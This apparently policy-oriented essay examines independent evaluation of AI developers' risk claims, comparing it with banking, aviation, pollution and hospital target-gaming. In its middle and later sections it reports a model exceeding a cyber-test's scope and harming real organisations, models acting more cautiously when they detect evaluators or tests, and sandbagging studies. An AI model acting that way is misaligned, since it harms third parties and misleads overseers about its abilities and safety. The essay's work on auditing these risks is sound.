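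A government tester is not paid by the developer, and it can publish results that few developers would choose to announce about their own products. On 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

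The episode also shows that government testers make mistakes. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as it usually did then, and has since stopped doing so. Public bodies need skilled staff to run such tests safely, and California may struggle to find them. Ziosi concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

### Banks that measure their own risk

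Bank regulators have combined self-assessment with outside checks since 1996. That year the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, began to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The bank builds and runs the model, and the supervisor approves it.

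Each day the bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A lower forecast lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a reason to underestimate its losses. The supervisor therefore counts exceptions, the days on which the actual loss was larger than the forecast. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

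| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Increase in the capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | None |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 13% to 28%, rising with each exception |
| 10 or more | Red | 33%, and the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty |

The yellow zone allows for bad luck, since an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, but only about 1 chance in 4,000 of producing ten or more. The test is worse at catching models that moderately underestimate losses. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A loss far above the forecast also counts the same as one that barely exceeds it.

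A bank can also change its model while the supervisor is still counting. In January 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase pushed the whole bank over its internal risk limit for four days. The bank ended the breach without selling anything, by adopting a new model that cut the unit's reported risk by about half. The unit went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report.

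*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that optimistic forecasts were more widespread. When a large bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its forecasts more often in the following quarter. This suggests that banks short of capital lowered their forecasts to save capital. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

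Banks also use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied loans that several American banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of the same borrower's risk, so differences between borrowers can't easily explain the gap.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) reached a similar conclusion about Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans in stages from the standard rules to rules based on the banks' own risk models, which allowed a comparison. Loans under the banks' models had lower estimated risk than loans still under the standard rules, but they defaulted more often. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known that the risk was higher than they told the regulator.

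In December 2017 the Basel Committee responded by adding a floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it must hold, can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formulas give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The Committee wanted to limit the large differences between banks' models and the capital a bank could save by making optimistic estimates.

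The floor makes an inaccurate bank model less profitable, because lowering the estimate from €70 billion to €50 billion no longer saves the bank anything, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. An AI regulator could do something similar by requiring basic security and misuse filters for every AI model above a certain size, whatever the developer's tests show. The developer's own assessment could then add safeguards but not remove the required ones. The drawback is that some harmless models would have safeguards they don't need, just as some careful banks hold more capital than their risks justify.

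### Why counting exceptions does not work for catastrophes

The count works because banks make a new forecast every day and can check it the next day. If an AI developer estimated that its models had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, checking that estimate in the same way would take 250 years. Even if the true chance were 1 in 10, the developer would have a 59% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe. By then it would have replaced the models several times, and the record would be weak evidence about the new ones.

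A regulator could check a developer's forecasts of events that are more common than disasters. The developer might have to predict how many working jailbreaks outsiders will find in the next quarter, how often its monitoring will miss a planted attack, or how well its next model will score on a hacking test. If it kept getting these wrong in its own favour, its estimates of rarer dangers would deserve less trust. But good forecasts of jailbreaks would not prove that a developer could estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

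### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on engineering analysis for failures too rare to measure by counting, and American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate much of the checking. For the Boeing 737 MAX, certified in 2017, Boeing employees approved many of the safety documents on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed these employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw around 1,500 of them across all of Boeing's programmes.

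The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing had to decide how serious a mistaken activation would be. It assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. It therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply.

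Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful. Faulty sensor readings then activated it repeatedly on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The official inquiries criticised both Boeing and the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS activation without simulating the sensor failure behind it, so the test left out the confusing set of alarms that pilots faced in both crashes. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives blamed faulty assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and grossly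 insufficient oversight. It found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the ten-second test. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure.

Boeing controlled the assumption that determined whether the FAA's strictest numerical limit applied, so it could avoid that limit without changing it or miscalculating a failure rate. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to review assumptions about human behaviour before delegating decisions on critical design features.

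AI developers make similar assumptions about people. A safety case that relied on OpenAI's 30-minute limit for handling serious alerts would have been wrong by a factor of five in the September incident. An outside judge should therefore check these assumptions as well as the model's test scores.

### How Anthropic judged its biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. To reach CB-2, it would have to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats its recent top models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the dispute is about CB-2.

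Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic gave only vetted users direct access to that model, and gave the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as an earlier model. In November 2026, it found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had also not crossed CB-2.

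This threshold is difficult to test because rare expertise depends partly on judgment about which approaches are worth trying and which results to distrust. No multiple-choice test measures that judgment well, so Anthropic relies heavily on experts who work with the model and assess its advice. Two careful experts could disagree about whether a model that is sometimes brilliant and sometimes badly wrong has replaced a specialist. Zvi agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

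Anthropic defined the CB-2 threshold, revised the definition in May 2026, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. Its verdicts may well be correct, and it has kept safeguards on models it judged to be below the threshold, which reduces the harm from a mistake. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is the closest thing to an outside judge. It is reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

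### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has accepted more outside scrutiny of its claims about AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). For example, it published its February 2026 sabotage report because ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold had become more subjective than it liked. If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had mitigated the most immediate risks of misalignment.

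Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the sabotage report and a revised version, and METR (2026) published a review of both in March. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and had shown METR further non-public material. The review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but Anthropic had the burden of proving it.

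In August Anthropic published a new report with a longer argument about misalignment. Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from known problems. It also listed weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report included Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude's own trustworthiness was part of what was being assessed.

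Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reason will weaken as models become more capable.

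They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether, but did neither. That is to the company's credit, since the review was unflattering, though reviewers who know their work can be vetoed may write more cautiously from the start.

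### A threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed

METR had much better access for its next review, which concerned the threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached that threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed around 15 key staff.

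It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

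Even with this much access, METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because its central estimate was almost exactly at the cut-off. The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and METR's best guess was about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is just short of doubling, whereas Anthropic was at the threshold if all the acceleration counts.

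When the evidence is this close, the rule for handling doubt matters more than who judges. OpenAI treated Astra as having reached its cyber threshold when it could not rule this out. The same rule would have counted against Anthropic in August, because METR found a crossing plausible even with better data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was less hesitant than the review. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as thinking Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

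METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had already been preparing its own analysis, so although the timing suggests that outside review can speed up an admission, nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done without METR.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to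 speed up too.

His second reason is serious, since a detailed account could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But withholding it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Giving a government agency a confidential copy would let someone else check the evidence without publishing it. Zvi suggested that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of AI agents going rogue inside their companies. Except where the report noted otherwise, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. Heavy redaction may therefore be a bigger problem for assessing how fast a company is progressing than for assessing whether its agents might go rogue.

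### What embedded evaluators can see

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving some outsiders access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access Anthropic is developing.

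| Level of access | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Material for a specific investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Broader | More internal information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can redact and they can object publicly | None named |
| Employee-like | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Much the same as for broader access | Six METR staff |

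Anthropic has given the METR team company laptops and office space, and encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only narrow categories of information. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed entirely.

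Anthropic accepted some of this openness only under pressure. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

Auditors who work among a company's staff can become too close to them to judge the company independently. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people, because he considers a million documents as useless to them as none. But he also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian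 Edwards, a law professor, called placing auditors among staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Those two demands conflict, and banking has never fully reconciled them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank supervisors can rotate their inspectors between banks, and the inspectors work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR's staff are not backed by an agency with that power.

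METR's finances make it more independent than an ordinary auditor. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer, so Anthropic's managers no longer make these decisions alone.

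A model's behaviour can also mislead independent evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator on an Anthropic laptop might therefore see more cautious answers than other users get, and overestimate how safe the model is for those users. The written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes the problem harder to detect.

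### What the December auditors can see and stop

Auditors are due by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord, but none of the dated commitments that Stan lists specifies what they may see. Each company can settle this in its own contract. A company could meet the deadline by giving auditors the access that METR has at Anthropic, or by giving them a file of policies and a few test results.

Qualified auditors will also be scarce. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Six companies looking for these experts at the same time will find few who have never worked for an AI developer or hoped to work for one.

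The Accord does not give auditors the power to stop a model. An auditor who finds that a model has crossed a threshold reports this to a committee of the company's own board and, if the contract allows, can tell the public. California could use published findings as evidence that the company had broken its framework or misled people about following it. If the findings stayed confidential, the decision would remain with the managers who had hired the auditor.

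## How targets distort the figures reported against them

An auditor who checks a developer's figures needs to know how the target itself may have changed them. The economist Charles Goodhart studied Britain's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets and wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that this happens because people change what they do when they know someone will use their data to control them.

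A target can distort a figure in at least four ways. The table applies them to an AI developer and to an ambulance service that has to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, as English services had to in the early 2000s.

| What happens | Ambulance service | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone falsifies the figure | Records 8 minutes 40 seconds as 7 minutes 55 | Reports a score that the model did not get |
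| Effort moves to whatever the target counts | Moves ambulances from villages to towns, where it can reach more calls in time | Trains the model on questions like those in the test |
| Effort goes to cases near the line | Speeds up nine-minute journeys and neglects twenty-minute ones | Improves a safeguard until it just passes, then stops |
| The test avoids finding the problem | Starts the clock late | Gives the model one attempt where an attacker would make fifty |

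Inspectors found that a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood also report strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns. The rules were unclear about when timing should start, and services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls as life-threatening.

All of these practices are forms of gaming, which means meeting a target in the reported figures without achieving its purpose. Falsification is the only form that requires lying. A manager who moves a depot may sincerely think the move improves efficiency, so the decision is hard to punish.

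### Looking for a pile-up at the line

Researchers can often detect gaming without seeing the true figures. Suppose a city reports a pollution index every day, and a day counts as good if the index is 100 or less. The weather pushes the index up and down, so readings of 99 should be about as common as readings of 101. From the rest of the year's readings, researchers might expect about 20 days between 96 and 100 and 18 between 101 and 105. If the city reports 30 and 8 instead, about ten days with readings above 100 seem to have been reported as good. Economists call this pile-up just inside a threshold bunching.

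Figures can bunch just under a limit without anyone lying. A mayor who closes factories when the air is getting worse will honestly bring some days under the limit. But mayors can't control the wind, so they can't reliably achieve 100 rather than 101. Honest effort should therefore leave a rounded hump in the figures, and a sharp step at the limit suggests that someone has adjusted them. This reasoning fails where people can control the result exactly. For example, a doctor who decides when a patient leaves the emergency department can honestly produce a sharp step at four hours.

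The method also misses some kinds of cheating. If a city takes ten points off every reading, the whole distribution moves down and no step appears.

### Chinese officials and their own figures

In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling would hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling for every category. Accidents are too random to stop exactly at a limit, so some officials probably adjusted the count.

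Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. Those incentives may have saved lives, or they may have given more officials a reason to hide deaths. A break in the reported figures at the ceiling can't show which happened or how many deaths went unreported.

Air pollution is a better test because China later took control of the figures away from local officials. Cities reported their own air quality, which made up 20% of their environmental grade. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic monitors got no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days were "blue-sky days", with a pollution index of 100 or less, and all 20 points if more than 85% were. Between those levels the score rose evenly, so each extra blue-sky day in a year added about a tenth of a point, while extra days above 85% added nothing.

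For *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily pollution readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They needed these because the formula for the public index can create a break even when nobody has manipulated the underlying data. For PM10, dust particles up to 10 micrometres wide, they found a suspicious break at the blue-sky limit in 61 cities, or 55% of those they could test. They would have expected about six by chance. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day counted as a blue-sky day.

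The suspicious readings were more common on clear, still days, when a low figure would look plausible. The rules accepted a daily PM10 average based on only 12 hours of readings, so staff could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment instead of inventing a number. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, later estimated that manipulation accounted for between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

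From about 2012, China's central government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent it their readings in real time. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 99.5 afterwards, while satellite readings showed no jump, so the cities had been leaving out roughly a third of the pollution.

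Changing a few readings from 102 to 99 could not have produced a gap that large. A test for bunching can therefore detect that a city's figures are wrong but badly underestimate the error. Greenstone and colleagues made separate estimates for 74 cities and found clear underreporting in 33, with more of it in poorer and more polluted cities.

Cities could still manipulate the readings after monitoring was automated, because they ran the stations. Staff sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose the firms, assigned them to cities and paid them, much as the researchers in Gujarat had done with factory auditors.

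Cities found a way around this too. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined the other contracts cities gave to these six firms. The probability that a city had awarded a contract to its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted again. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities, collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement.

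Cities chose when to sign these contracts, so the evidence is less reliable than an experiment's. But it shows that the usual advice, that someone other than the developer should assign and pay AI auditors, is incomplete. Even then, an auditor who hopes to sell the developer consulting work, or relies on it for free access to models, has a reason to be lenient.

### English hospitals

England's health service had similar problems with its figures, but the targets also helped patients a lot. From 2001 the government published yearly star ratings for hospitals and other health organisations, based heavily on a few targets. Managers with poor results could lose their jobs. The eight-minute target for ambulance response had existed since 1996 without such consequences, and in 1999–2000 some services met it for only 40% of calls. After it began to count towards the ratings, the worst service reported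 nearly 70%.

Hospitals and ambulance services supplied much of the data themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, but probably not enough to explain the 19-point gap. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

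Bevan and Hood also describe hospitals that met targets without falsifying anything:

- Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government was measuring waits.
- Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours of entering.
- One target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

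In the worst case they report, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Waits in England did fall, according to *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), which tested the reported improvements by comparing England with Scotland. Scotland had much the same health service but did not threaten managers over waiting times. Relative to Scotland, the share of people on English waiting lists who had waited more than six months for planned treatment fell by about 20%, and the share who had waited more than a year fell by close to 60%. The size of the difference depended on which records were used, but both published and unpublished data showed that waits had fallen.

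Propper and colleagues could not examine side effects with these data. According to OHE (2016), a seminar summary from a British health economics institute, a later study found that the quality of care had not suffered, judging by death and readmission rates. These rates are averages, and would probably not reveal harm like that done to the eye patients.

The four-hour emergency target was harder to study because the government applied it to every English hospital at once. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) got around this with a bunching analysis, which compared actual departure times, with their very large spike at four hours, to an estimate of the smooth distribution expected without the target. Patients affected by the target spent 21 minutes less in the department on average. Those whose departures staff had moved from just after four hours to before it left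 59 minutes sooner.

Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. Gruber and colleagues took the data on deaths from official mortality records, so hospitals could not have produced this result by altering the waiting times they reported. The estimate assumes that staff did not choose unusually healthy patients to hurry through, and the patients' recorded characteristics showed little sign of such selection.

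Hospitals also met the target by admitting patients who would otherwise have gone home. Most of these admissions seem to have been placeholders that stopped the clock, and they helped raise what the government paid for inpatient care by about 5%. The fall in deaths seems to have come from the shorter waits, because it varied across groups of patients with how much their waits had changed, but not with how much their chance of admission had changed.

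The four-hour target distorted medical decisions but saved lives. Managers under pressure to meet it could cheat, but they could also have patients treated faster, as the government wanted.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Changing who takes the measurement does not help if the test itself is the problem. Before a new car goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must show that the car meets pollution limits. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. The manufacturer normally does the test, and the Environmental Protection Agency can repeat it.

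Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test, partly from how little the steering wheel moved. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down in normal driving. The laboratory figures were accurate, and an honest auditor who repeated the test would have got a similar result.

The cheating came to light after engineers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board and published the results in 2014. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015 after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU has since added emissions tests on the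 road.

### Why a developer might not declare a threshold

AI developers have a similar reason to report low figures for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it accepted that its own policy had this problem. GovAI explains that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because it would then have had to adopt stricter safeguards or pause.

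Having an incentive does not mean that anyone acted on it, and researchers can't test AI developers' results for bunching as Ghanem and Zhang did with ten years of daily readings for each city. A developer reaches only a few verdicts a year, and most of its thresholds are not numerical, so results cannot bunch below them.

A developer's verdicts alone don't show whether it is reluctant to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reported a series of near misses for several Claude models. A reluctant developer would report such a series, but so would an honest one whose models were steadily approaching the threshold.

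Later events fit the argument about incentives without proving it. By the time Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, the main consequences were only reporting and work towards its published safety goals. This may have made the declaration easier, but its models had also improved, and METR had just questioned its earlier verdict. OpenAI, by contrast, declared Astra Critical even though this meant restricting work on the model.

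Softer consequences may make companies more candid, but they also reduce the pressure to improve. The English waiting-time targets worked as well as they did because managers feared losing their jobs. But a developer can honestly stay below a threshold for dangerous capabilities only by building a weaker model, which few developers want to do. Penalties for crossing that threshold therefore mostly reward developers for distorting the figures they report. If the limit is instead on how often safeguards fail, a developer can avoid the penalty by improving the safeguards, so a regulator that can choose would do better to attach penalties to that limit.

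### Low scores from weak elicitation

A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything if its testers do not try hard to bring out what the model can do. Anthropic reported that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques for doing this, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, which gives the model several attempts and counts the best one.

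Best-of-N scoring, which counts a task as completed if any of N attempts succeeds, can greatly raise a model's score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 10% for one attempt, 47% for six, 52% for seven and 99.5% for fifty. If every task on a test were like this, the model would score below a 50% cut-off with six attempts per task and above it with seven.

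The right number of attempts to give a model in a test depends on what a real attacker could do. A hacker can try to break into a computer fifty times and see which attempt works. An amateur trying to make a biological weapon may have no way to tell which of fifty protocols is correct, so a best-of-N score, which counts only the model's best attempt, would exaggerate how much the model helps.

Elicitation can be weak even when a developer acts in good faith. Anthropic disclosed the gaps itself and thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. It also explained that finishing one round of tests late had let staff improve their elicitation. A strict deadline makes a developer's conduct easier to check, but it can lead to lower and less reliable scores.

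In 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, OpenAI trained its own copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, because attackers would be able to retrain the models too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that even this version did worse than o3, a model OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. A low score means much more after that kind of effort. A regulator could require developers to report how many attempts they allowed, what tools they provided and how much extra training they did, so that outsiders could judge a score by the effort behind it.

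### Training that improves only the score

Developers want high scores on tests of usefulness and safety, so they are tempted to train for the test. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one, which later ranked 32nd.

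*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the launch. Publishing only the best of many results raises the reported score even without special training. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through random error, the highest score will average about two standard deviations above their true level.

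Training on test questions matters more for safety limits than for leaderboards. It makes a model look more dangerous on a hacking test, which at worst causes a false alarm, but it makes a model look safer than it is on a test of honesty or refusals. Under xAI's former limit on dishonesty, for example, a developer could train a model to tell the truth in situations like those in the MASK benchmark, and the model might still lie in others.

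New questions, like those OpenAI wrote for Astra, help expose this. But if a model has learned how to behave in a certain kind of test, new questions in the same style may not reveal it. As with Volkswagen's cars, testers would need to observe the model in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

### Where the comparison with officials fails

An AI model can end up gaming a test without anyone deciding that it should. By contrast, a city official has to decide to cheat, and some of the engineers at Volkswagen knew about the software. Training adjusts a model towards whatever raises its score, including shortcuts its developers never noticed. Models also increasingly produce text saying that they appear to be in a test. If a model behaves better for that reason, the results can mislead an honest developer as easily as a regulator.

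A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at Britain's AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. The researchers recommended giving models extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden abilities. The experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would underperform without being trained to.

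In other ways a model is easier to check than a city or a hospital, because testers can copy it and run the same task a thousand times while changing one detail, such as who the user appears to be. No one can repeat a day in a city, with the same weather but a different mayor, to see whether the city would report different figures.

AI testers have no independent measurement like the satellite data that researchers compared with official air pollution reports. The amount of dust over a city doesn't depend on how hard anyone looks for it, but a model's measured ability depends on the tools, time and training that testers give it. Two competent teams can therefore get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake.

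## How thresholds are revised over time

People behave differently when they expect a limit to change. A manager who thinks good results will raise next year's target has a reason to hold back this year, a problem Soviet planners struggled with for decades. A developer whose model is about to cross a threshold has a reason to move the threshold, and AI companies have given outsiders more reason to worry about this than about holding back.

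### When meeting a target raises it

Soviet ministries usually set a factory's plan by adding a few per cent to its output from the year before, which they called planning from the achieved level. A ministry did not know how much a factory could produce, so last year's output was the best evidence it had. Managers earned bonuses for meeting and exceeding the plan, but a factory that exceeded it by a lot got a much harder plan the next year, so managers held back effort. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

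Martin Weitzman calculated the size of the ratchet effect in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit produced above the target, and next year's target rises by a fraction λ of the excess. The manager discounts future income at an interest rate r.

Suppose the bonus is 100 roubles a unit, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.1. One extra unit this year earns 100 roubles. It also raises next year's target by half a unit, which costs the manager 50 roubles. If output has returned to normal by then, the planner takes back half of the increase, so the extra unit costs 25 roubles the year after, then 12.5, and so on. Discounted at 10% a year, these losses come to about 83 roubles. The manager keeps about 17, or one sixth of the bonus. The general formula is:

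real incentive = b / (1 + λ/r)

Here λ/r is 5, so the bonus is divided by 6. A manager who expects to leave soon cares less about future targets, so with a 50% chance of leaving each year, the manager in this example would keep about 70% of the bonus.

The formula assumes that planners lower a target after a bad year as readily as they raise it after a good one. If they never lowered it, the extra unit would cost 50 roubles every year, equivalent to 500 roubles today, and the manager would lose money by producing it.

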